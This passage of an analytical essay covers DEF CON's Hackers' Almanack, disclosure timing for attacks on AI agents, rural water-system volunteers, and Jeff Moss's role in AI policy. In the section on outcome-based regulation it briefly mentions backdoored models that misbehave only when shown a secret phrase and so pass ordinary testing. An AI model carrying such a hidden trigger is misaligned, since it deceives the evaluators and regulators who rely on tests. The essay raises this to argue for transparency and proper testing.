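Shostack wrote that with AI, "the only organization that has a kerfuffle" is often the one that runs the system. If a chatbot can be provoked into insulting its user, publishing the trick puts no other company at risk, and keeping it secret mainly spares the developer embarrassment.

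That was a fair point about many chatbots in early 2025, but it applies to fewer AI systems now. Publishing an attack on an agent that reads a company's email could harm everyone who writes to the company. Publishing a way around the safeguards of a model like Mythos could harm people who have never used the model. In such cases the old reason for secrecy applies again, as long as the developer can fix the problem. For models that people download and run themselves, the developer can release a better version but cannot recall the old copies, so delaying publication achieves less.

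Cattell and Shostack can both be right if the delay before publication depends on who would get hurt. A researcher could publish evidence of biased job advice immediately, but give a developer several weeks to fix an agent that leaks customers' files.

### The 2026 edition and its call for standards

DEF CON announced the second edition of the Hackers' Almanack on February 12, 2026. It covered attacks by AI more than attacks on AI. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) lists demonstrations from DEF CON 33 in which AI agents solved hacking challenges and found previously unknown flaws. Other researchers poisoned the code libraries that AI developers build on, and cloned the voices of air traffic controllers.

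Braun told Forcepoint about a researcher who entered an AI system in a hacking contest and left it to work alone. It finished in the top 10 percent, even though the researcher started it late. DEF CON reported a similar case at its own 2025 capture-the-flag contest, where a judge told a member of the team Blue Water that the team's AI agent had already solved a challenge. The organisers expected this to be normal by 2026.

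Braun said that hackers discuss such things a year or more before policymakers do. The talks partly support him, since they took place in August 2025 and Mythos made AI hacking a mainstream worry the following spring. But the Almanack is annual and came out six months after the talks, so officials who relied on it had much less warning than people who attended.

The edition calls global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative". It says non-governmental standards bodies that are trusted worldwide should take over, because industry has not solved the problem. The demonstrations in the Harris School's release show that AI has become good at attacking, which makes proper testing more urgent, but they do not establish that the standards are performative. Showing that would require examples of companies that met the standards and still released unsafe models.

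In his interview, Braun proposes bringing together industry, government, academics and hackers, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did for its cybersecurity framework. He would prefer something shorter than that framework, a list like the 18 security controls published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Courts could then treat the list as the ordinary standard of care without waiting for legislation, and a company that ignored it and suffered a breach would have trouble defending itself. The drawback is that somebody has to be harmed, sue and win before other companies feel much pressure.

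He exaggerated when he implied that NIST had produced nothing comparable for AI, since its AI Risk Management Framework dates from 2023. But that framework covers risks of every kind and isn't a short list of security measures. His main fear is that criminals will steal a model with strong hacking abilities because its developer doesn't know how to protect it. He mentioned reports of unauthorised users gaining access to one such model, though he wasn't sure which.

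The second edition also expects less from government than the first. The first relied on CISA, declaring that it was time for change when "DEF CON, FDA, and CISA are aligned". The second says that "secure by design" remains a slogan, citing ships that run outdated systems and surveillance devices that secretly record in schools and public housing. The editions do not contradict each other, since manufacturers could have ignored good advice. But CISA shrank between the two editions, and the second looks to bodies outside government for AI standards. Braun still wants government to take part, which is sensible because companies are more likely to follow a standard that a regulator or a large public buyer accepts.

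AI red teaming was nearly the headline of the AI chapter again. Braun said the first idea was that it was "still bullshit" while AI was winning hacker competitions, but Moss found this too confusing, and they chose something simpler.

### The water volunteers

Franklin's volunteer arm has had more practical effect than the Almanack, though on a small scale. The Almanack's first edition reported 331 volunteers and six water utilities in four states. By the summer of 2026, Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The volunteers have reached roughly one in 2,400 of the approximately 50,000 community water systems in the United States.

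Most of the work is basic. Volunteers change default passwords, map equipment that earlier contractors never documented, and set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, learned enough from her volunteer to show officials from neighbouring towns how to do some of this work. Some utilities dropped out because they had more pressing problems, such as lead pipes. Franklin also found that most of the free products security companies offer to utilities, which Braun called "free like a puppy", are useless to them because they require expensive equipment or a consultant to read the results.

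On August 7, 2026, after a wave of attacks on water systems that officials tentatively linked to Iran, Franklin and the National Rural Water Association opened the Water Watch Center. Franklin will pay security firms to monitor utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people and is seeking charitable grants to cover the cost (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). When the monitoring software detects a problem, the utility can fix it or call a volunteer. Braun has said since 2025 that the federal government should eventually take over this work.

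The connection with AI is weak so far. In Scientific American's *The hackers protecting America's water supply*, Geller explained that many recent attackers found devices exposed to the internet and logged in with default passwords, which takes no AI. Braun is particularly interested in utilities that cool AI data centres, because he expects hostile states and criminals to target them.

### Press attention and policy adoption

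The Almanack's first edition got good publicity. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) appeared within a week, while heads of state and AI executives were meeting in Paris to discuss AI. It set out Cattell's argument and the comparison with CVE, and noted that technology companies and the Trump administration were paying less attention to AI safety. Later coverage of Franklin has been mostly about water.

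Evidence of adoption could include a standards body citing the Almanack, an agency requiring developers to link model cards to disclosure programmes, or a member of Congress questioning a witness about it. Franklin had good reason to publicise any such success when it released the second edition, but the Harris School's announcement named none and described the findings as things that governments "still haven't fixed". Three months later, Braun was still complaining that AI security had no agreed definition.

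Officials may have used the Almanack without saying so. But AI Village also promotes Cattell's ideas elsewhere, so even a rule that closely resembled his proposal might not have come from the Almanack. There is at least some evidence of institutional support for the volunteers. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security warnings, has told its members how to join.

The Almanack's tone may also limit its use in government. Swearing in a chapter title helps attract reporters, but it would probably make agency lawyers reluctant to cite the report. The same edition urges governments to reconsider their objections to vigilantes who hack ransomware gangs, which few agencies could endorse. Cattell's proposal is much easier to adopt. Without a new law, a government department buying an AI system could use the contract to require a statement of what the model is for, the evaluations that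 test it and an address for reporting flaws.

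## Jeff Moss's case for hackers in AI policy, and the objections

The Almanack helps only those officials who choose to read it. Moss has also advised governments in person since June 2009, when Janet Napolitano, the US homeland security secretary, swore him in to her 16-member advisory council, according to InternetNews' *Black Hat founder Jeff Moss joins DHS Advisory Council* (2009). In a profile by the news site The Messenger, reposted by Muffett (2023) as *Meet Joe Biden's Favorite Hacker*, Moss recalled that he had agreed to comment occasionally on government reports and learned he was being considered for the council when the security-clearance forms arrived. He said he left after failing "the political vetting that the Trump administration introduced".

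In 2021 Moss joined CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, where he led a technical council of researchers and other security specialists. CISA gave the council a topic, and the members met online about once a week to hear from experts and agree on recommendations. The agency then told them which recommendations it would accept, change or reject, and explained why. These responses make it much easier to trace the effect of the advice, and few other channels between hackers and government produce them. However, the council's December 2023 report covered programming languages that prevent memory errors, not AI.

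ITWeb's speaker biography *Jeff Moss* describes his work for CISA and ONCD as past and his seat on the UK Government Cyber Advisory Board as current.

### What hackers know that officials don't

Moss likes to explain the value of hackers with an example about locks. A manufacturer may advertise a lock as perfectly secure when a hacker can open it with a ballpoint pen, so anyone who wants the best lock should ask "people who like taking apart locks". Hackers also have less reason than the manufacturer to keep quiet about such a flaw.

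This comparison suits some questions about AI better than others. A researcher who gets an AI agent to leak a customer's files has shown that the product fails, much as the pen does. But when Moss opened Black Hat in August 2023, he wanted people to discuss questions such as who should be responsible for an algorithm and what they thought about training data, according to Dark Reading's *Black Hat Opens With Call to Steer AI From Predictions to Policy* (2023). Taking a model apart cannot settle whether a photographer deserves payment for the pictures in its training data. Both hackers and photographers may have good opinions on that. Moss appears to recognise the limits of technical skill, since he also looked for experts in fields such as cognitive psychology when he recruited for CISA's council.

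AI has made even the technical part harder. When Moss opened Black Hat in 2025, he asked who felt they really understood what was going on and answered "Nobody", according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025). Hackers can still show that a safeguard fails without knowing why, and a regulator can use that evidence. But they have less basis for predicting which rule would fix the failure.

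Hackers' findings can also be misused. DEF CON opened its voting machine village in 2017, and Moss estimates that it advanced the security of the machines by "a decade or more". After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, people who denied the result distorted the village's findings to support false claims of fraud. Moss said he had not expected the village to play such a political role, and he now warns hackers that their work may have political implications they don't yet see. AI researchers should take the warning seriously, because a company could easily quote a red-team result out of context to attack a competitor.

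### Whether governments are early on AI

Moss made his argument about timing in the same 2023 speech. *Black Hat 2023 Keynote* (Crouse, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We've never really seen governments get ahead of things." He contrasted AI with the early internet and concluded that "we have a chance to participate in the rule-making". *Black Hat USA* (Gately, 2023) reports the same point in almost the same words.

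Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, called the premise "entirely false" in *Deception From a BlackHat Conference Keynote About Regulating AI* (2023). He argued that AI is at least as old as the internet, so a government that was ahead of it would have acted by about 1973. He also argued that good regulation has always looked ahead, citing seat belts and the Communications Act of 1934.

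Moss's examples are not very strong. The 1934 act dealt with telephones and radio, which were in wide use by then, and seat belt laws came decades after the mass-produced car. Those rules prevented later harm, but they were not written ahead of the technology. His point about the age of AI is better. Banks and employers were using automated scoring long before ChatGPT, mostly without any law written for AI, so governments look early only if AI is dated from the arrival of generative AI.

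Moss was largely right on that narrower subject. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect six days after his speech. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. By comparison, the World Wide Web had been public for about seven years when Congress passed the DMCA in 1998.

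Among the early efforts, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was never binding, and President Biden's order on AI did not last.

The European law also shows why an early start leaves room for outsiders to contribute. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A researcher who knew how these models failed could have been very useful then, whether or not any hackers took part.

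Moss's conclusion doesn't depend on his account of history. US agencies have had to invite public comment on most proposed regulations since 1946, so hackers could have taken part in rule-making even when governments moved slowly.

Moss sounded less hopeful in a February 2026 statement published by the Harris School of Public Policy. He said that over DEF CON's 33 years "policymakers could not keep up with the exploits and vulnerabilities" that researchers had found. This and his earlier praise for governments that were getting ahead can both be true, because a parliament can pass an AI law quickly and still hear about a new kind of attack a year late. Moss was also describing three decades of security research, and the subjects he named, such as cryptography, privacy and the liability of companies that sell vulnerable products, did not include AI.

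### What Moss wants from the rules

Moss has said more about why hackers should take part than about what AI law should contain. His epilogue to *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* is the clearest guide to his values. He writes that he has seen more attempts in this century to keep knowledge out of the public domain, and that market forces have made the internet "more centralized, more controlled, more monitored and more brittle than ever before". He would prefer an open and decentralised internet. He also argues that technical experts cannot solve many security problems alone, because they have social and regulatory sides that a wider public needs to understand.

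The epilogue does not discuss AI, but its argument applies easily to an industry in which a few companies own the most capable models. DEF CON took up the same concern in 2026 by choosing "Agency" as the theme of DEF CON 34. Faile (2026), a first-time attendee, explains in *DEF CON 34* that the theme meant people controlling their own data and choosing technology that works for them. It did not refer to AI agents.

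Moss came closer to proposing a policy when he spoke in Singapore in April 2026. He called for transparency, regulation based on outcomes and closer work between policymakers and security researchers, according to HTX's *Jeff Moss urges global collaboration in AI advancement on Day 2* (2026). HTX, the Singapore government agency that develops technology for the police and other public safety services, hosted him and mostly paraphrased his remarks.

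Outcome-based regulation sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. For example, a rule might forbid a bank's chatbot to reveal one customer's balance to another, without requiring any particular filter. Such a rule should appeal to officials who share Cairncross's worry about prescriptive regulation. It would also give hackers a clear role, since someone has to test whether the chatbot can be made to reveal a balance.

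Testing is limited because it reveals only the outcomes that the tester manages to produce. HTX's account mentions hidden malicious behaviour in models whose workings nobody can inspect. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase would pass an ordinary test. Regulators would therefore need to know how the developer trained and secured the model, which is presumably why Moss also asks for transparency.

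He also told the broadcaster CNA that companies and their employees could be exposing sensitive data through "shadow AI", which generally means AI tools staff use without their employer's approval (CNA's *'Shadow AI' emerging as major cybersecurity threat*). Employers can do a lot about that without a new law.

### The price of a seat at the table

By 2025 Moss was giving a more defensive reason to take part. Poulson quotes him telling a news outlet owned by the security company Recorded Future that without "a seat at the table", "the decision might be made against you". Hackers have good reason to worry about this, because they have spent years fighting government proposals to weaken encryption, and the laws that threaten their research came from legislators who seldom had to test a system for flaws.

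It can take hackers a long time to gain a formal role in policy-making. In August 2023 the researcher Matt Suiche wrote to Dailydave, a security mailing list, that he had noticed a culture shift towards policy-making. Another contributor, k8e (2023), replied in favour of policy work but described years of meetings that "mostly did not concern us" before an invitation to join official councils. People with a supportive employer can spend years in such meetings more easily than students or freelance researchers can, so the hackers whom officials hear from most are probably not typical.

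Moss has mixed feelings about hackers gaining a voice in policy. They had long asked for one, he told The Messenger, but once they are involved "it's kind of hard to complain from the outside". He wants to know that officials took hackers' advice seriously and weighed it against other advice, but he accepts that they may have valid reasons to reject it.

That is a reasonable attitude for an adviser, but it sets a low standard for the whole project. A government could meet it by listening for ten years without changing anything. Hackers would do better to insist that agencies explain their responses, as CISA did for Moss's council, and to spend less time on agencies that refuse. Moss similarly advises hackers to avoid agencies with a history of ignoring outsiders.

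Poulson believes that DEF CON has already given up too much for a place in policy discussions. He argues that the convention has aligned itself with the US military while keeping its countercultural image. He cites the Army's AI contest and the weapons maker Anduril's sponsorship of the Maritime Hacking Village in 2025, where events dealt heavily with a possible conflict over Taiwan. Two years earlier, a military cyber association had honoured Moss by inducting him into its "Order of Thor".

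The dispute became public on August 8, 2025, when Moss interviewed Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, on stage at DEF CON 33. According to Poulson, Moss ended the interview by drinking a jello shot beside Nakasone and shouting "Go Army". Jeremy Hammond, who had gone to prison for hacking the intelligence company Stratfor in 2011, then called Nakasone a war criminal and shouted "Free Palestine". DEF CON ejected him. At the closing session, organisers reported two "left wing" removals and said both people had "earned" them.

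Many conferences would remove someone for heckling a speaker, so the ejection alone does not show that DEF CON suppresses criticism of the military. The next day, the researcher Micah Lee used a DEF CON talk to call an American air strike in Yemen a war crime, and the audience applauded. Moss had also asked federal staff to stay away in 2013, which suggests he does not always put his government contacts first. Poulson gives no example of a sponsor or agency blocking a talk.

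He is more persuasive about how friendly the interview was. In his account, the hard question about AI came at Nakasone's private press briefing that morning, when Poulson asked how a Chinese company's alleged use of language models for propaganda differed from American plans to equip special operations forces with the same technology. Nakasone answered that the two countries were not equivalent on the rule of law. That answer addresses who is using the technology but not what it does. The audience in the main hall would have benefited from hearing the exchange.

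The government also benefits from the relationship. *Jeff Moss on DEF CON and its shadow power* (Temple-Raston and Powers, 2025) describes DEF CON as a place where the government "quietly recruits from the back of the room". An agency that wants to hire hackers has a reason to be pleasant to them whether or not it wants their views on AI.

### Bahrain and Singapore

Poulson also objects to DEF CON's expansion into Bahrain and Singapore, which he calls authoritarian countries with military ties to the United States. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet is based in Bahrain. DEF CON described its 2025 event there as "very successful" and announced another for November 11 and 12, 2026.

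DEF CON Singapore ran from April 28 to 30, 2026, with 11 villages. Yap (2026) reported for HTX, in *Inside DEF CON Singapore*, that HTX organised the event with DEF CON and that the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a defence ministry agency, was a strategic partner. Visitors tried to cut the connection between a robotic dog and its controller. A government minister helped start the final of a hacking contest in which 40 people worked on problems involving AI and connected devices.

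Officials attend the Las Vegas convention as guests, whereas a government agency was one of the organisers of DEF CON Singapore and ran its own village on public safety there. One participant was sceptical about this at first but wrote that "the vibe turned out to be really good" (uzyn (2026), in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*). This is some evidence in the arrangement's favour, although people who strongly objected to it probably stayed at home.

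While there, Moss defended working across borders in general terms. "All problems are global problems," he said, adding that barriers to communication make a system more brittle. This is a good argument for sharing information about flaws, since the same AI models are used in many countries and an attacker can be anywhere. But it leaves open what would happen if a local researcher's talk embarrassed the agency that organised the event.

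The expansion also fits awkwardly with the Almanack. Braun's foreword to the first edition urges democracies to work with hackers in a contest against autocracies, and the second edition praises tools that help civilians evade surveillance. DEF CON could reduce the tension by publishing its agreements with host governments, including any limits on what speakers may present. A talk in Singapore or Bahrain that criticised the host government's surveillance would be even better evidence of DEF CON's independence.

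### Whom Moss can speak for

Moss founded and runs DEF CON, but nobody elected him to represent hackers. The people who buy badges to attend don't get a vote, and governments choose him for their committees. Jen Easterly said he was one of the first people she consulted when she became CISA's director. An official who wants to reach thousands of hackers naturally has to start with somebody, but this gives one man's contacts and opinions a lot of weight.

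Some people go further and claim that hackers can represent everyone who uses technology. Moss discussed hackers' role in representing users on a 2023 SC Media podcast, *The intersection of hacking, technology, and civil society with Jeff Moss*. Hackers and users often want the same thing, such as a product that doesn't leak their data, but they can also disagree. A hacker may want full access to an AI model to test it, while a user may prefer tight restrictions that make fraud harder.

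Hackers also disagree among themselves. After Hammond's removal, the journalist Lorax Horne wrote that real hackers "get kicked out of DEF CON". Hackers on Planet Earth, a separate convention, has taken a more confrontational line on AI. Its organisers complained publicly that the AI companies they invited had declined to join open and challenging discussions, according to a summary of the statement shared by n0p_sled in *Hackers on Planet Earth · statement on AI*. An official who met only the AI companies' partners at DEF CON might never hear from these critics.

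Moss can still speak with authority about what researchers have demonstrated at his convention, because others can check the demonstrations, but he has much less authority to say what hackers want from an AI law. He dealt with this problem sensibly when he recruited for CISA's council, by looking for a range of opinions and for people who had never worked with government. Officials who consult him on AI could ask for the same range, including someone who thinks hackers should not advise them at all.
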